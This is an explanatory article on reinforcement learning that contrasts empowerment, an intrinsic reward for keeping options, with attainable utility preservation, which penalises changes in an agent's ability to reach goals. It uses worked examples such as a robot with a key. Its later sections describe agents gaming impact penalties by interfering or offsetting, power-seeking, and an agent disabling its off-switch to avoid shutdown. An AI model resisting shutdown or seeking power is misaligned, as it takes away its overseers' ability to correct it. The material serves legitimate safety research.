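# Empowerment as an intrinsic drive and penalties on gaining attainable utility

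## Why one design rewards options and another penalises them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Two methods in this field measure an agent's options, meaning what it could still bring about from its current situation, but treat them in opposite ways. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposes a measure that is high when an agent's actions can lead to many different futures, and suggests that agents should seek such situations. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes attainable utility preservation (AUP), which subtracts reward whenever an action changes the agent's ability to achieve goals, whether the action increases that ability or reduces it.

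Empowerment grew out of research on how animals and robots could act sensibly when nobody has set them a task, while AUP came from AI safety research, where researchers worry that an agent will ruin something else while completing its task.

### A robot, a key and a locked door

A robot stands in a room with a key at its feet. The room's only door is locked, and a storeroom and two more rooms are behind it. The robot can take the key, walk to the door, push the door, or do nothing (the "no-op"). Pushing opens the door only if the robot holds the key. The designer gives the robot a reward of 1 when it enters the storeroom and nothing before that.

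Computer scientists describe such a situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has states (where the robot is, and whether it holds the key) and actions. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, and a reward function assigns a number to each step. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and learning means finding the policy that yields the most discounted reward.

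The value of a state is the discounted reward that an agent can expect from there under a given policy. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a Q-value as the expected return from starting in a state, taking a particular action and following the policy afterwards. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that, in the standard setting, at least one policy achieves the highest value in every state at once. We can therefore refer to the optimal value of a state without saying which policy achieves it.

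Let γ be 0.9. The robot's best course takes three steps: take the key, walk to the door, and push. The reward arrives on the third step, so it is discounted twice, and the optimal Q-value of taking the key is 0.9² = 0.81. If the robot does nothing for one step before following this course, the reward arrives one step later, so the Q-value of doing nothing is 0.9³ = 0.729.

A designer can compute Q-values for any reward function, even one the robot isn't pursuing. For example, Q-values for a function that rewards standing in the farthest room measure how well placed the robot is to achieve that goal, though nobody has given it the goal. AUP relies on this kind of calculation, and Turner and colleagues use "attainable utility" to mean the most reward an agent could collect under a given reward function.

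### Why designers add a drive

The robot in the example learns nothing until it is through the door. If it starts by choosing among its four actions at random, its first three actions will be the right ones in the right order one time in 64, and any other first three earn zero. Standard simulated environments are much harder. In Farama's *Door Key*, an agent on a grid of up to 16 by 16 squares must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green square. It receives between 0.1 and 1 for success, depending on speed, and 0 for failure. According to the documentation, this sparse reward makes the task hard for classical algorithms. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, give the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* as the usual benchmark. The player moves between rooms collecting keys and torches, and rewards are so rare that simple random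 exploration almost never finds them.

A designer could add small rewards along the way by hand, but Aubret and colleagues note that this usually takes expert knowledge and that the resulting reward function often contains errors. In a navigation task, rewarding the agent for getting closer to the goal requires someone to have already computed the shortest path, which is the problem the agent was meant to solve.

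An intrinsic drive rewards the agent for something it can compute from its own situation, whatever the task. Aubret and colleagues compare a student who does mathematics homework out of interest with a classmate who does it for the grade. Some intrinsic drives reward surprise or learning progress, while empowerment rewards having options. In *Empowerment* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani distinguish it from curiosity, because an agent that has high empowerment in its surroundings but knows little about them has no reason, on this measure, to explore.

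In an early large-scale test of empowerment, *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) placed an agent in one of two rooms with a door between them. They gave it only the pixels of the scene and no external reward, and estimated the empowerment of each position over the next five actions. Before the agent had the key, empowerment was highest around the key. Once it had the key, the peak moved to the door. An agent that moves towards higher empowerment would therefore pick up the key and go to the door, as a designer who had put a sparse reward behind the door would want. But Salge and colleagues warn that an agent that maximises empowerment will not go to the state someone wants it to reach if that state offers few options.

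### Counting influence in bits

Klyubin and colleagues point out that the number of available actions is a poor measure of an agent's options, because several actions may have the same result and one action may have several results. They instead used information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. They treat the agent's action as a signal sent into the world, and what the agent later senses as the signal received.

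Suppose the robot is at the door and can only push or wait. Without the key, both actions leave it where it was, so an observer who sees only where the robot ends up gets zero bits of information about which action it took. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) gives the general condition for zero empowerment, which is that every action leads to the same next state. With the key, pushing puts the robot in the storeroom and waiting leaves it in the first room, so the observer can tell which action it took. If the two actions are equally likely, the observer gets one bit of information.

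Mutual information is the average amount that one variable reveals about another. Salge and colleagues write it as I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X). H(Y), the entropy, is the uncertainty about the result before the action is known, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Mutual information depends on how often the robot takes each action. If a robot that holds the key always pushes, the result is completely predictable and the mutual information is zero. If it pushes nine times in ten, the mutual information is about 0.47 bits.

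Channel capacity does not depend on how often the agent actually takes each action. It is the highest mutual information that any mix of actions can produce. At the unlocked door, this is one bit, reached when the robot pushes and waits equally often. Noise lowers the capacity. If the lock jams half the time, a robot still in the first room may have pushed or waited, and the capacity drops to about 0.32 bits. More distinguishable results raise it. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent in the middle of a grid that can move to any of four neighbouring cells, for a capacity of two bits. Empowerment is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its future states, so it measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it does.

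### Why designers add a penalty

A different problem arises when the reward function leaves something out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room, with a vase in the shortest path. Because the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, even if this saves only a moment. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short-circuit sockets or scrape walls, and nobody can list every such harm in advance.

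Turner and colleagues take time into account by treating reward design as a repeated game in which the designer writes a reward function, the agent optimises it, and the designer corrects the mistakes they see. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place does little harm, because the next correction fixes the mistake, but a correction comes too late if the robot has already broken expensive equipment.

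An impact penalty penalises an agent for changing the world more than necessary, but it is hard to define what counts as change. Amodei and colleagues first consider measuring the distance between the present state and the starting state. They reject this because the agent would also resist changes caused by nature or other people. Comparing the result with what would have happened had the agent stayed passive works better, although suddenly stopping is not really passive for a robot carrying a heavy box. The distance between states also depends on how the designer describes the room, so a spinning fan can count as either constant or always changing.

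AUP instead measures change by its effect on the agent's abilities. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which represent goals the agent does not pursue, and AUP penalises actions that change how well the agent could achieve them. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, and damaging a machine interferes with everything one could make on it. The goal the designer should have specified is unknown, but an action that leaves most goals as attainable as before has probably left that one attainable too. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP and replaces its Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions.

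### What the two designs do with the key

Now change the robot's task. It has to sweep the first room, and it needs no key for that.

Under an empowerment drive, the robot has reason to take the key anyway, because having the key at the door raises its empowerment from zero bits to one, and there are more rooms beyond the storeroom. Amodei and colleagues use nearly the same example, in which an agent locked in a small room has more empowerment if it has a key, but they use it when considering whether a designer might penalise empowerment.

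AUP penalises the robot for taking the key. Suppose one of the auxiliary reward functions gives 1 for entering the storeroom. The robot's Q-value for that reward is 0.81 if it takes the key and 0.729 if it does nothing, and the penalty is based on the difference, 0.081. The difference is small because the robot could still take the key a moment later. If a caretaker is about to carry the key away, a robot that waits can never enter the storeroom, so the Q-value of doing nothing falls to 0 and the difference rises to 0.81.

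The two designs conflict only over gains. If the robot already holds the key and drops it down a drain, its empowerment falls and its attainable utility changes, so both designs discourage dropping it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) similarly observes that maximising empowerment would discourage an agent from causing irreversible side effects, but would also encourage it to interfere with its surroundings.

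Both designs are defensible. An agent that will receive its task later, or that cannot yet see how to earn any reward, does well on average to keep and gather options. Salge and colleagues observe that people think it is better to own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle in view and without working through the courses their lives might take. Options serve as a proxy for being prepared. Klyubin and colleagues give other examples: money widens what a person can do, a chimpanzee of higher rank has more choice of mates, and play in the board game Othello improved when players began to value mobility, the number of moves open to them.

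Penalising gains is meant to keep the agent correctable. Turner and colleagues concede that this looks odd at first, since nobody minds an agent becoming better at the right goal. But the designer has to remain able to install the right goal. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that hides in the factory gains attainable utility by comparison, because an agent that is off achieves nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. The sweeping robot is a milder example, since a supervisor can no longer confine it by locking the door once it carries the key. Many gains do not make an agent harder to correct. A robot that learns to sweep under a low shelf is no harder to switch off, but a penalty based only on the size of the change will apply to some harmless improvements as well as the dangerous ones.

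Both arguments start from the premise that options help with nearly any goal. Giving an agent more options therefore helps the designer if the agent has the intended goal, but works against the designer if it has a different one, so the choice between reward and penalty depends largely on how much the designer trusts the goal. Turner and colleagues make a similar point when they suggest loosely interpreting the weight on their penalty as the designer's belief about how wrong the reward function might be.

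### Three questions

A designer can always give one agent both the drive and the penalty by adding an empowerment bonus to its reward function and subtracting a penalty for gains in attainable utility. But if both terms respond to the same thing, they offset each other, and the one with the larger weight determines whether the agent seeks or avoids options. Combining them is useful only if empowerment and attainable utility sometimes change differently, or if the two terms apply to different options, at different times, or to different agents.

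In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They prove that in MDPs with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. If that carries over to real systems, an agent may gather options as a means to its task, even without a drive to do so. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reviews the wider argument that this tendency leads to catastrophe and finds gaps in it, including that agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the others for one. The remaining questions are what an empowerment drive adds to this tendency and how much of it a penalty can remove.

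The last question is whose options should count. Empowerment as a drive and AUP both measure the agent's own options. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticises impact measures for recording what the agent's actions foreclose from the agent's perspective, rather than measuring what humans can do. Heitzig and Potham's *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes rewarding an AI system for people's ability to attain a wide range of goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) tries to connect that kind of measure with the older measure of empowerment in bits. Under a proposal like Heitzig and Potham's, the robot would pick up the key and hand it to the person in the room. That might end the conflict between rewarding options and penalising them,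 or the conflict might reappear in another form, since a robot may need options of its own to help people, and a person who holds the key can shut someone else out.

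## Empowerment as a reward for reachable futures

When the robot is at the locked door, looking one action ahead is enough to show the key's value, but most options take more than one action to use. If the robot is a few steps from the door, no single action takes it through, so a one-action measure gives the same value with or without the key. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) therefore defined empowerment over sequences of actions.

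The agent picks n actions in advance and carries them out. Let A be the sequence and S what the agent's sensor reads after the last action. The dynamics of the world fix p(s|a), the probability of each reading after each sequence. The n-step empowerment of the agent's present state is the capacity of the channel from A to S:

E = max I(A; S), taken over all probability distributions p(a) on the sequences.

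If the sensor reads the complete state of the world, E measures how much information the agent's actions alone could pass to the state n steps later.

### Counting states in a world without chance

In a deterministic world, each action sequence A leads to exactly one final state S. H(S|A) is therefore zero, and the mutual information H(S) − H(S|A) is simply H(S). This entropy is highest when all reachable states are equally likely, which the agent can arrange by choosing a reachable state uniformly at random and then a sequence that leads there. If k states are reachable, each has probability 1/k, and the entropy is log₂ k. Empowerment in a deterministic world is therefore the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps.

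Suppose an agent can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put, and stays where it is if it walks into a wall. In the middle of a long corridor it can reach n cells on either side as well as its own. At a dead end it can go only one way, and at a hub where four long corridors meet it can go four ways. On an open floor, Klyubin and colleagues count 2n² + 2n + 1 reachable cells. These counts give the following values in bits:

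| Position | Reachable cells | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 5 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | n + 1 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 2.58 | 3.46 |
| Corridor | 2n + 1 | 1.58 | 2.32 | 3.46 | 4.39 |
| Hub | 4n + 1 | 2.32 | 3.17 | 4.39 | 5.36 |
| Open floor | 2n² + 2n + 1 | 2.32 | 3.70 | 5.93 | 7.79 |

An agent that maximises empowerment will leave the dead end and, if it starts close enough, stop at the hub. Because of the logarithm, going from two reachable states to four adds as much empowerment as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The count doesn't depend on what the states contain, so a cell with a charging point adds no more than one without.

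Klyubin and colleagues computed empowerment for every cell of a 10 × 10 maze. With a horizon of ten steps, the cells with high empowerment were roughly those with a short average distance to the rest of the maze, which makes them good places for an agent to wait when it does not yet know its destination.

Their second example shows why the definition refers to a sensor. They put a box on an open floor and looked five steps ahead. If the box was fixed, it blocked some paths, and empowerment near it fell slightly, from 5.93 bits to as little as 5.86. If the agent could push the box, empowerment near it rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could bring about around 220 combinations of its own position and the box's. When they removed the box's position from the sensor reading, the agent could still push the box, but every cell had 5.93 bits because empowerment counts only effects that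 the agent can perceive.

### Variety minus unpredictability

When actions have random outcomes, counting reachable states is not enough. In H(S) − H(S|A), the first term measures how varied the outcomes are, and the second measures how unpredictable they remain when the action is known.

An agent on a dry floor that can step to any of four neighbouring cells has a variety of two bits and an unpredictability of zero, so its one-step empowerment is two bits. On a slippery floor where one move in five goes in a random direction, the variety is still two bits, but the unpredictability is about 0.85 bits, so empowerment falls to about 1.15 bits. On sheer ice, every move goes in a random direction, so the unpredictability is also two bits and empowerment is zero. The agent ends up in the same four cells on all three floors, and if it picks its moves evenly, it reaches each cell equally often.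 It still has a reason to keep to the dry floor, because its actions fully determine which cell it reaches there.

Noise that doesn't change the effects of actions doesn't reduce empowerment. If a lamp in the room flickers at random, the sensor reading gains one bit of variety and one bit of unpredictability. These cancel, so an empowerment-maximising agent is indifferent to the lamp, although it avoids the ice.

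### Why the definition takes a maximum

Mutual information is easier to compute if the agent's actions are assumed to be equally likely, but this assumption can understate the agent's influence. Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, give the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last to another. With equal probabilities, the agent almost always ends up in the first state, and the mutual information is about 0.05 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), close to the value for an agent with no influence. But this agent can choose between two futures, so the capacity is 0.69 nats, or one bit, which the agent reaches by taking the last action half the time.

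Long horizons make the problem worse. In another of their examples, an agent has two actions and may fall into a state it can never leave. Over five steps it can take 32 action sequences, many of which end in the trap. If every sequence is equally likely, the effective number of outcomes from one starting state drops from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five. Maximizing over the sequence probabilities keeps the number at 2, since a careful agent could still choose between two results.

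Effective empowerment is a related quantity that leaves out the maximum and uses the agent's actual behaviour, so it measures the influence the agent exerts rather than its potential influence.

### Computing it in small worlds

Researchers usually find the maximum with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, a 1970s procedure for computing channel capacity. It starts by giving every action sequence the same probability. It then scores each sequence by how distinctive its results are, using the average of ln[p(s|a)/p(s)], where p(s) is the probability of result s under the current mix of sequences. It multiplies each sequence's probability by e raised to its score, rescales the probabilities to sum to one, and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

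In the example with 100 actions, each of the 99 common actions starts with a score of ln(1/0.99), about 0.01, and the odd action starts with a score of ln(1/0.01), about 4.6. The update multiplies the odd action's probability by 100 and barely changes the others. After rescaling, the odd action has probability one half and the other 99 share the rest. Every score is now ln 2, about 0.69, and the procedure is finished. Mohamed and Rezende show that one update is always enough in a deterministic world, because it divides each sequence's weight by the number of sequences that end in the same state.

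The algorithm needs more rounds in noisy worlds, and the number of action sequences soon becomes a problem. An agent with five actions has 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost ten million of ten. In Jung and colleagues' version for continuous states, the work per round grows with the square of the number of sequences. The algorithm also needs the transition probabilities and sums over all states, and a black-and-white image of 20 × 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states.

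### Estimating it in large worlds

Mohamed and Rezende avoid the sum over states by looking at the channel from the other end. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(A) − H(A|S), the uncertainty about the action sequence before anyone sees the result, minus the uncertainty afterwards. The second term is hard to compute exactly, but a neural network can learn to guess which actions led from a given start to a given end. They call this network's distribution q the decoder. No guesser can do better on average than the true probabilities, so the decoder's error can only overstate the remaining uncertainty. This gives a lower bound:

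I(A; S) ≥ H(A) + E[ln q(a | start, end)]

The bound is exact when the decoder's predicted probabilities match the true ones. The method needs only examples of actions and their outcomes, so it works without specifying or learning the transition probabilities.

Training alternates between two steps. First, the decoder learns from the agent's recent experience by supervised learning. Then a second network, which proposes action sequences, shifts towards those that the decoder can recover from their results. Two sequences with the same result are hard to tell apart, so proposing both gains little. Another output learns to predict a state's empowerment directly, so after training a single pass through the network gives the estimate.

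Mohamed and Rezende checked the method in rooms with at most 400 states, where Blahut-Arimoto could compute the exact values. In a layout with two rooms, the estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact values and an R² of 0.90. The estimated and exact maps peaked in the same places, which is what matters to an agent that only compares states. The larger worlds, which include flowing lava and a pursuing predator, have no exact values for comparison, so the evidence there is the agent's behaviour. It walled itself off from the lava and learned to escape the predator. A lower bound can also mislead if the decoder is worse in some states than in others, because the states where it is worse will seem to offer fewer options than they do.

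### From a value to behaviour

Empowerment assigns a number to each state, and a designer still has to turn that number into actions. An agent that followed the mix of action sequences that achieves the maximum would wander over everything within reach, because that mix tests all the agent's options evenly. In most experiments, the agent instead estimates the empowerment of the state each single action leads to, takes the action with the highest value, and repeats the calculation from the new state.

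Mohamed and Rezende list other ways to use empowerment as a reward. A planner can maximise the discounted sum of empowerment, which lets the agent cross a region of low empowerment to reach one where it is higher. A designer can also reward only the change in empowerment from one state to the next, so that the agent is rewarded once for gaining options and loses the same amount of reward if it gives them up.

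### Feedback and horizon

Klyubin and colleagues' definition is open-loop, because the agent fixes all n actions before it sees any results. A closed-loop version lets later actions depend on earlier observations. In a deterministic world whose state the agent knows, the two versions give the same value, because the agent can predict everything it will observe.

With noise, open-loop and closed-loop empowerment can differ. Suppose a gust pushes a drone one metre left or right at random, after which the drone can fly one metre either way. If it must choose its direction before the gust, it ends up back at its starting point half the time whichever direction it chose, and its empowerment is half a bit. If it can choose after the gust, it can always return to the starting point or always move away from it, and its empowerment is one bit. The open-loop value therefore understates what an agent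 can do by correcting itself. Salge and colleagues report that most work uses the open-loop version because it is much easier to compute. They hypothesised that the difference would be small in most settings.

The choice of horizon makes more difference in practice. With n = 1, an agent in a tiny cell whose walls are one step away has the same empowerment as an agent in an open field. With n = 2, empowerment is the same throughout the corridor leading to the hub, except within one cell of the hub, so an agent farther out has no reason to walk towards it. A very long horizon removes the differences altogether. In the 10 × 10 maze, an agent that looks 100 steps ahead can reach every cell from every other, so each cell has an empowerment of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. An agent that can do everything from everywhere has no reason to prefer one place to another, a problem Salge and colleagues call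 the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

The horizon especially affects how empowerment responds to rare opportunities. Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a 5 × 5 grid. Empowerment rose where a passenger was waiting and up to two steps away, because the taxi could pick the passenger up from there within three actions. Farther away, the passenger did not raise it. They call such places gateways, and the robot's key is another example. A planner that adds up empowerment over the long run could still reach a gateway, but an agent that only compares neighbouring states could miss it.

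The designer decides what empowerment rewards by choosing the sensor and the horizon, even though its inventors describe it as universal. In continuous worlds the designer must also choose how much noise to add. If there is too little, every action has a distinct result and all states tie for the maximum, while too much makes the results hard to tell apart. Jung and colleagues chose these settings by trial and error for each task.

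### Balancing without a goal

Jung and colleagues tested empowerment on three standard control problems, without any external reward. In the first, a pole hangs from a motor that is too weak to lift it in one go, so the agent has to swing it back and forth to build up speed. The agent could choose among five levels of force and evaluated all 125 sequences of three actions, using a known model of the physics. It swung the pole up and kept it upright for the rest of the 20-second run. Its movements were close to those of a controller computed to bring the pole upright as fast as possible.

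This is probably because the effects of small differences in force grow near the upright position, as the pole starts to fall one way or the other, so different actions soon lead to clearly different states. When the pole hangs down, gravity pulls it back towards the same place.

The second problem was a bicycle that counts as fallen once it leans more than 12 degrees. After a fall no action has any effect, so empowerment is zero. From a wide range of starting angles and roll speeds, the agent kept the bicycle upright for 20 seconds, and in many of the failed cases no rider could have prevented the fall. The third was an acrobot, a two-part figure hanging from a bar that can apply force only at the hips. The agent swung it up into a handstand and held it there, but the designers had given the agent a ready-made balancing action that works only close to the handstand. By maximizing empowerment,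 the agent reached the handstand and selected that action, but it did not discover how to balance.

In all three tasks, the agent has to avoid states where its actions make no difference. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that an agent asked to hold the pole at an oblique angle would fail, because the upright position has more empowerment. The experiments show that empowerment can replace a hand-written goal when the goal is to remain in control.

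### Rebuilding the surroundings

In the control problems, the agent could only move itself. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) let an agent alter its world, a small three-dimensional grid of earth blocks inspired by *Minecraft*. The agent had twelve actions, including moving, picking up a block, placing it and destroying it. It had a perfect model of how the world worked and looked 15 steps ahead. There are about 15 quadrillion action sequences of that length, so the agent tried 1,000 at random and counted the different locations it could end up in.

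They first ran the same program in three bodies, for 1,000 turns each, in a world 3 blocks wide, 3 deep and 8 high. An agent that could climb one block dug down and used the earth to build staircases. A flying agent, for which blocks are only obstacles, cleared out the middle of the world. An agent that could neither climb nor fly mostly stayed where it was, because it could not get back out of a hole.

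The third agent's empowerment included locations it could reach by digging down, although it never dug. Empowerment counts futures the agent could still reach, even when choosing one rules out the others or leaves the agent unable to return. Salge and colleagues mention a variant, sustainable empowerment, that counts only states from which the agent can get back.

An agent placed in a world that another kind of agent had rebuilt usually had less empowerment than in a world it had rebuilt for itself. For instance, the climber's staircases mostly obstructed the flyer. Each agent improved the world for its own body, and the reward gave no weight to other agents' bodies.

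In a second experiment, a stream of lava divided the world, and the agent died if it was next to lava. Here too the reward had no term for death, but the agent avoided dying because its actions would then have no effect, leaving it with zero empowerment. A robot that someone has switched off also has zero empowerment. The agent usually took a block from a safe distance, placed it over the stream and crossed to the larger side. It built this bridge without planning to, because holding a block gave it more options than not holding one, and placing the block gave it still more.

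In a third experiment, lava spread over the ground every five turns. Some agents built a small island, others dug a cave and sealed it behind them, and a few stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. None died in about 50 trials. The agents' behavior varied because the random sampling affected which action they chose when several had nearly equal value.

These worlds are small, and the agent could simulate them perfectly. Sampling also biases the estimate towards states that the agent can reach in many ways. If one sequence in 1,000 leads to a location, a sample of 1,000 finds it only about 63% of the time. Salge and colleagues consider this bias a benefit, since options with many routes are harder to lose. Despite these limits, the experiments show that a reward for options can lead an agent to rebuild its surroundings without being asked.

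### A reward that does not fade

Curiosity and novelty bonuses, which designers also use when the task reward is rare, depend on the agent's history. A simple novelty bonus pays 1/√N on the Nth visit to a state, so the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. Rewards for surprise or learning progress also shrink once the agent can predict its surroundings. Empowerment depends instead on what the agent can do from its present state. With a two-step horizon, the hub is worth 3.17 bits on both the first visit and the hundredth. Salge and colleagues write that this kind of motivation still gives the agent a reason to act when there is nothing new to learn.

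This persistence can interfere with the task. Suppose a designer gives the agent a bonus of 0.1 per bit of empowerment at every step, with a discount factor of 0.9, and finishing the task ends the run with a reward of 1. Staying at the hub forever is worth about 3.2, so the agent does better by never finishing. A novelty bonus that starts at 0.3 would also delay the agent, because finishing one step later reduces the value of the task reward by only 0.1. But by the tenth visit to the hub, the novelty bonus would be below 0.1, and the agent would do better to finish. Rewarding only the change in empowerment avoids the problem, since an agent that stands still then gets no bonus.

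The two kinds of reward also treat unexplored places differently. An agent that has never entered a room may have a poor model of it, and if the model predicts results that look random, the room will seem to offer little empowerment. Salge and colleagues warn that the agent may then avoid a room where it would have had many options, even though exploring would give it more empowerment in the long run.

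Jung and colleagues dealt with this by combining the two. In a further test with the pole, the agent had to learn the physics as it acted. Where its model was uncertain, the program raised the estimated empowerment towards the highest possible value, which led the agent to try unfamiliar actions. The agent reached steady performance after 3 episodes. RMAX, a standard algorithm that treats every unvisited state as attractive, needed between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided up the states, though it performed somewhat better in the end. The comparison does not isolate the effect of empowerment, because the two agents also used different methods to learn their models. In the empowerment agent, the bonus for uncertainty had largely disappeared within the first episode, while the reward for empowerment continued to make the agent hold the pole upright.

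## Attainable-utility penalties and why they charge for gains

An empowerment bonus pays an agent for its options as long as it has them, whereas AUP charges it for changing them. Turner and colleagues define the reward for taking action a in state s as follows:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Q_i(s, no-op)

R is the task reward, Q_i is the attainable utility under the i-th auxiliary reward function, and λ is a weight the designer sets. Both sums run over the auxiliary reward functions. Dividing by SCALE removes the effect of the auxiliary rewards' arbitrary units. If the designer doubled all the auxiliary rewards, PENALTY and SCALE would both double and their ratio would stay the same. This version of SCALE needs positive auxiliary rewards. If they aren't all positive, the designer can divide by the penalty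 of some mild action instead.

The agent can learn the auxiliary Q-values and the Q-values for R_AUP at the same time from the same experience, and Turner and colleagues prove that ordinary Q-learning converges for all of them.

### What the key costs

The sweeping robot from the earlier example, with the key at its feet, now has two auxiliary functions. One gives a reward of 1 for entering the storeroom, and the other gives a reward of 1 for reaching a window two steps away in the first room. In this example, γ is 0.9 and λ is 0.67.

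| Auxiliary function | Q if it takes the key | Q if it does nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the storeroom | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.081 |
| Reach the window | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |

PENALTY is 0.081 and SCALE is 0.729 + 0.81 = 1.539, so the scaled penalty is 0.67 × 0.081 / 1.539, or about 0.035. The robot will take the key only if doing so improves its sweeping by more than 0.035.

If the caretaker is about to carry the key away, doing nothing is worth 0 under the storeroom function. PENALTY rises to 0.81, SCALE falls to 0.81, and the charge becomes 0.67.

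If the robot already holds the key and drops it down a drain, its Q-value for the storeroom falls from 0.81 to 0. PENALTY is again 0.81, but SCALE is 1.62, so the charge is only 0.335. The charge for gaining the option is twice the charge for losing it because SCALE measures what the robot would have had if it had done nothing. With this SCALE, the charge for a pure loss never exceeds λ, since the agent can't lose more than everything it had, but the charge for a gain has no such limit.

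Finishing a task can also count as a total loss of attainable utility. If reaching the goal ends the episode, every auxiliary Q-value drops to zero and the penalty is exactly λ. A goal with a reward of 1 is then worth 1 − λ, and in Turner and colleagues' experiments no agent with λ above 1 finished by reaching the goal. They suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough.

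### Choosing the baseline

The formula compares each action with a baseline of doing nothing at that step. Other baselines are possible, and in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna and colleagues built small simulated worlds to show what goes wrong with them.

The most obvious baseline is the starting state. In one of their worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which it can reach just as quickly without touching the dish. But once the person eats the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state. Agents with either an attainable-utility penalty or a relative-reachability penalty (explained below) took the dish off the belt to prevent this. An agent with no penalty usually left the dish alone.

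The inaction baseline avoids this problem by comparing the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. In another environment, however, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent is rewarded for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the intact vase counts as a difference at every later step. If each step adds a penalty of 0.5 and 15 steps remain, the total penalty is 7.5. The agent can avoid most of it by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. Agents with this baseline did this under most versions of the penalty.

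AUP's stepwise inaction baseline resets to the current state at every step. Once the vase is safely on the floor, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent receives no further penalty for having rescued it. Putting it back would be a new change with its own penalty. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, agents with attainable-utility or relative-reachability penalties avoided both interference and offsetting when the penalties used this baseline.

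The stepwise baseline depends on inaction being harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The penalty measures change relative to that crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but a designer would have to specify such a baseline separately for each kind of task.

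### Choosing what counts as a change

The designer also needs a deviation measure, which quantifies how far an action's result is from the baseline. One option is the difficulty of returning to the baseline state. This measure reaches its maximum as soon as returning is impossible, so an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking a hundred.

Relative reachability considers every state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state as γ raised to the number of steps needed to get there, or zero if the agent can't get there at all. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

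d = (1/|S|) Σ max(reachability from baseline − reachability from present state, 0)

The sum runs over all |S| states. In one test, a box blocks the agent's way. Pushing it down wedges it in a corner, while pushing it right takes slightly longer but leaves it movable. The agent can't get back to exactly where it started after either push, so the simpler measure gives both the maximum penalty and the agent takes the shorter path. Relative reachability penalizes the downward push more because it puts more states out of reach.

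AUP measures value under auxiliary reward functions instead of reachability. With one auxiliary function per state, each giving a reward of 1 the first time the agent reaches its state, the two measure nearly the same thing. But relative reachability counts only losses, while AUP takes the absolute value of each change and so counts gains too. Designers can combine either measure with either rule. When the robot takes the key, the storeroom becomes easier to reach. This adds nothing to the penalty under the losses-only rule, but AUP adds the full increase.

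### The argument from the off-switch

The argument for penalizing gains is that an agent can gain a lot of attainable utility by avoiding shutdown. Suppose an auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent remains on, with discount factor γ = 0.996. An agent that stays on forever receives a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ) = 250, and one that is switched off immediately receives 0. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, disabling the switch raises attainable utility from 0 to 250. A penalty on losses alone would be max(0 − 250, 0) = 0, whereas a penalty on the absolute difference would be 250.

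The same rule also penalizes the agent for switching itself off when nobody was going to, because its attainable utility falls from 250 to 0. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the blog post that proposed AUP, describes the result as respect for the expected status quo, meaning that the agent accepts a shutdown it expects and doesn't cause one that nobody intended.

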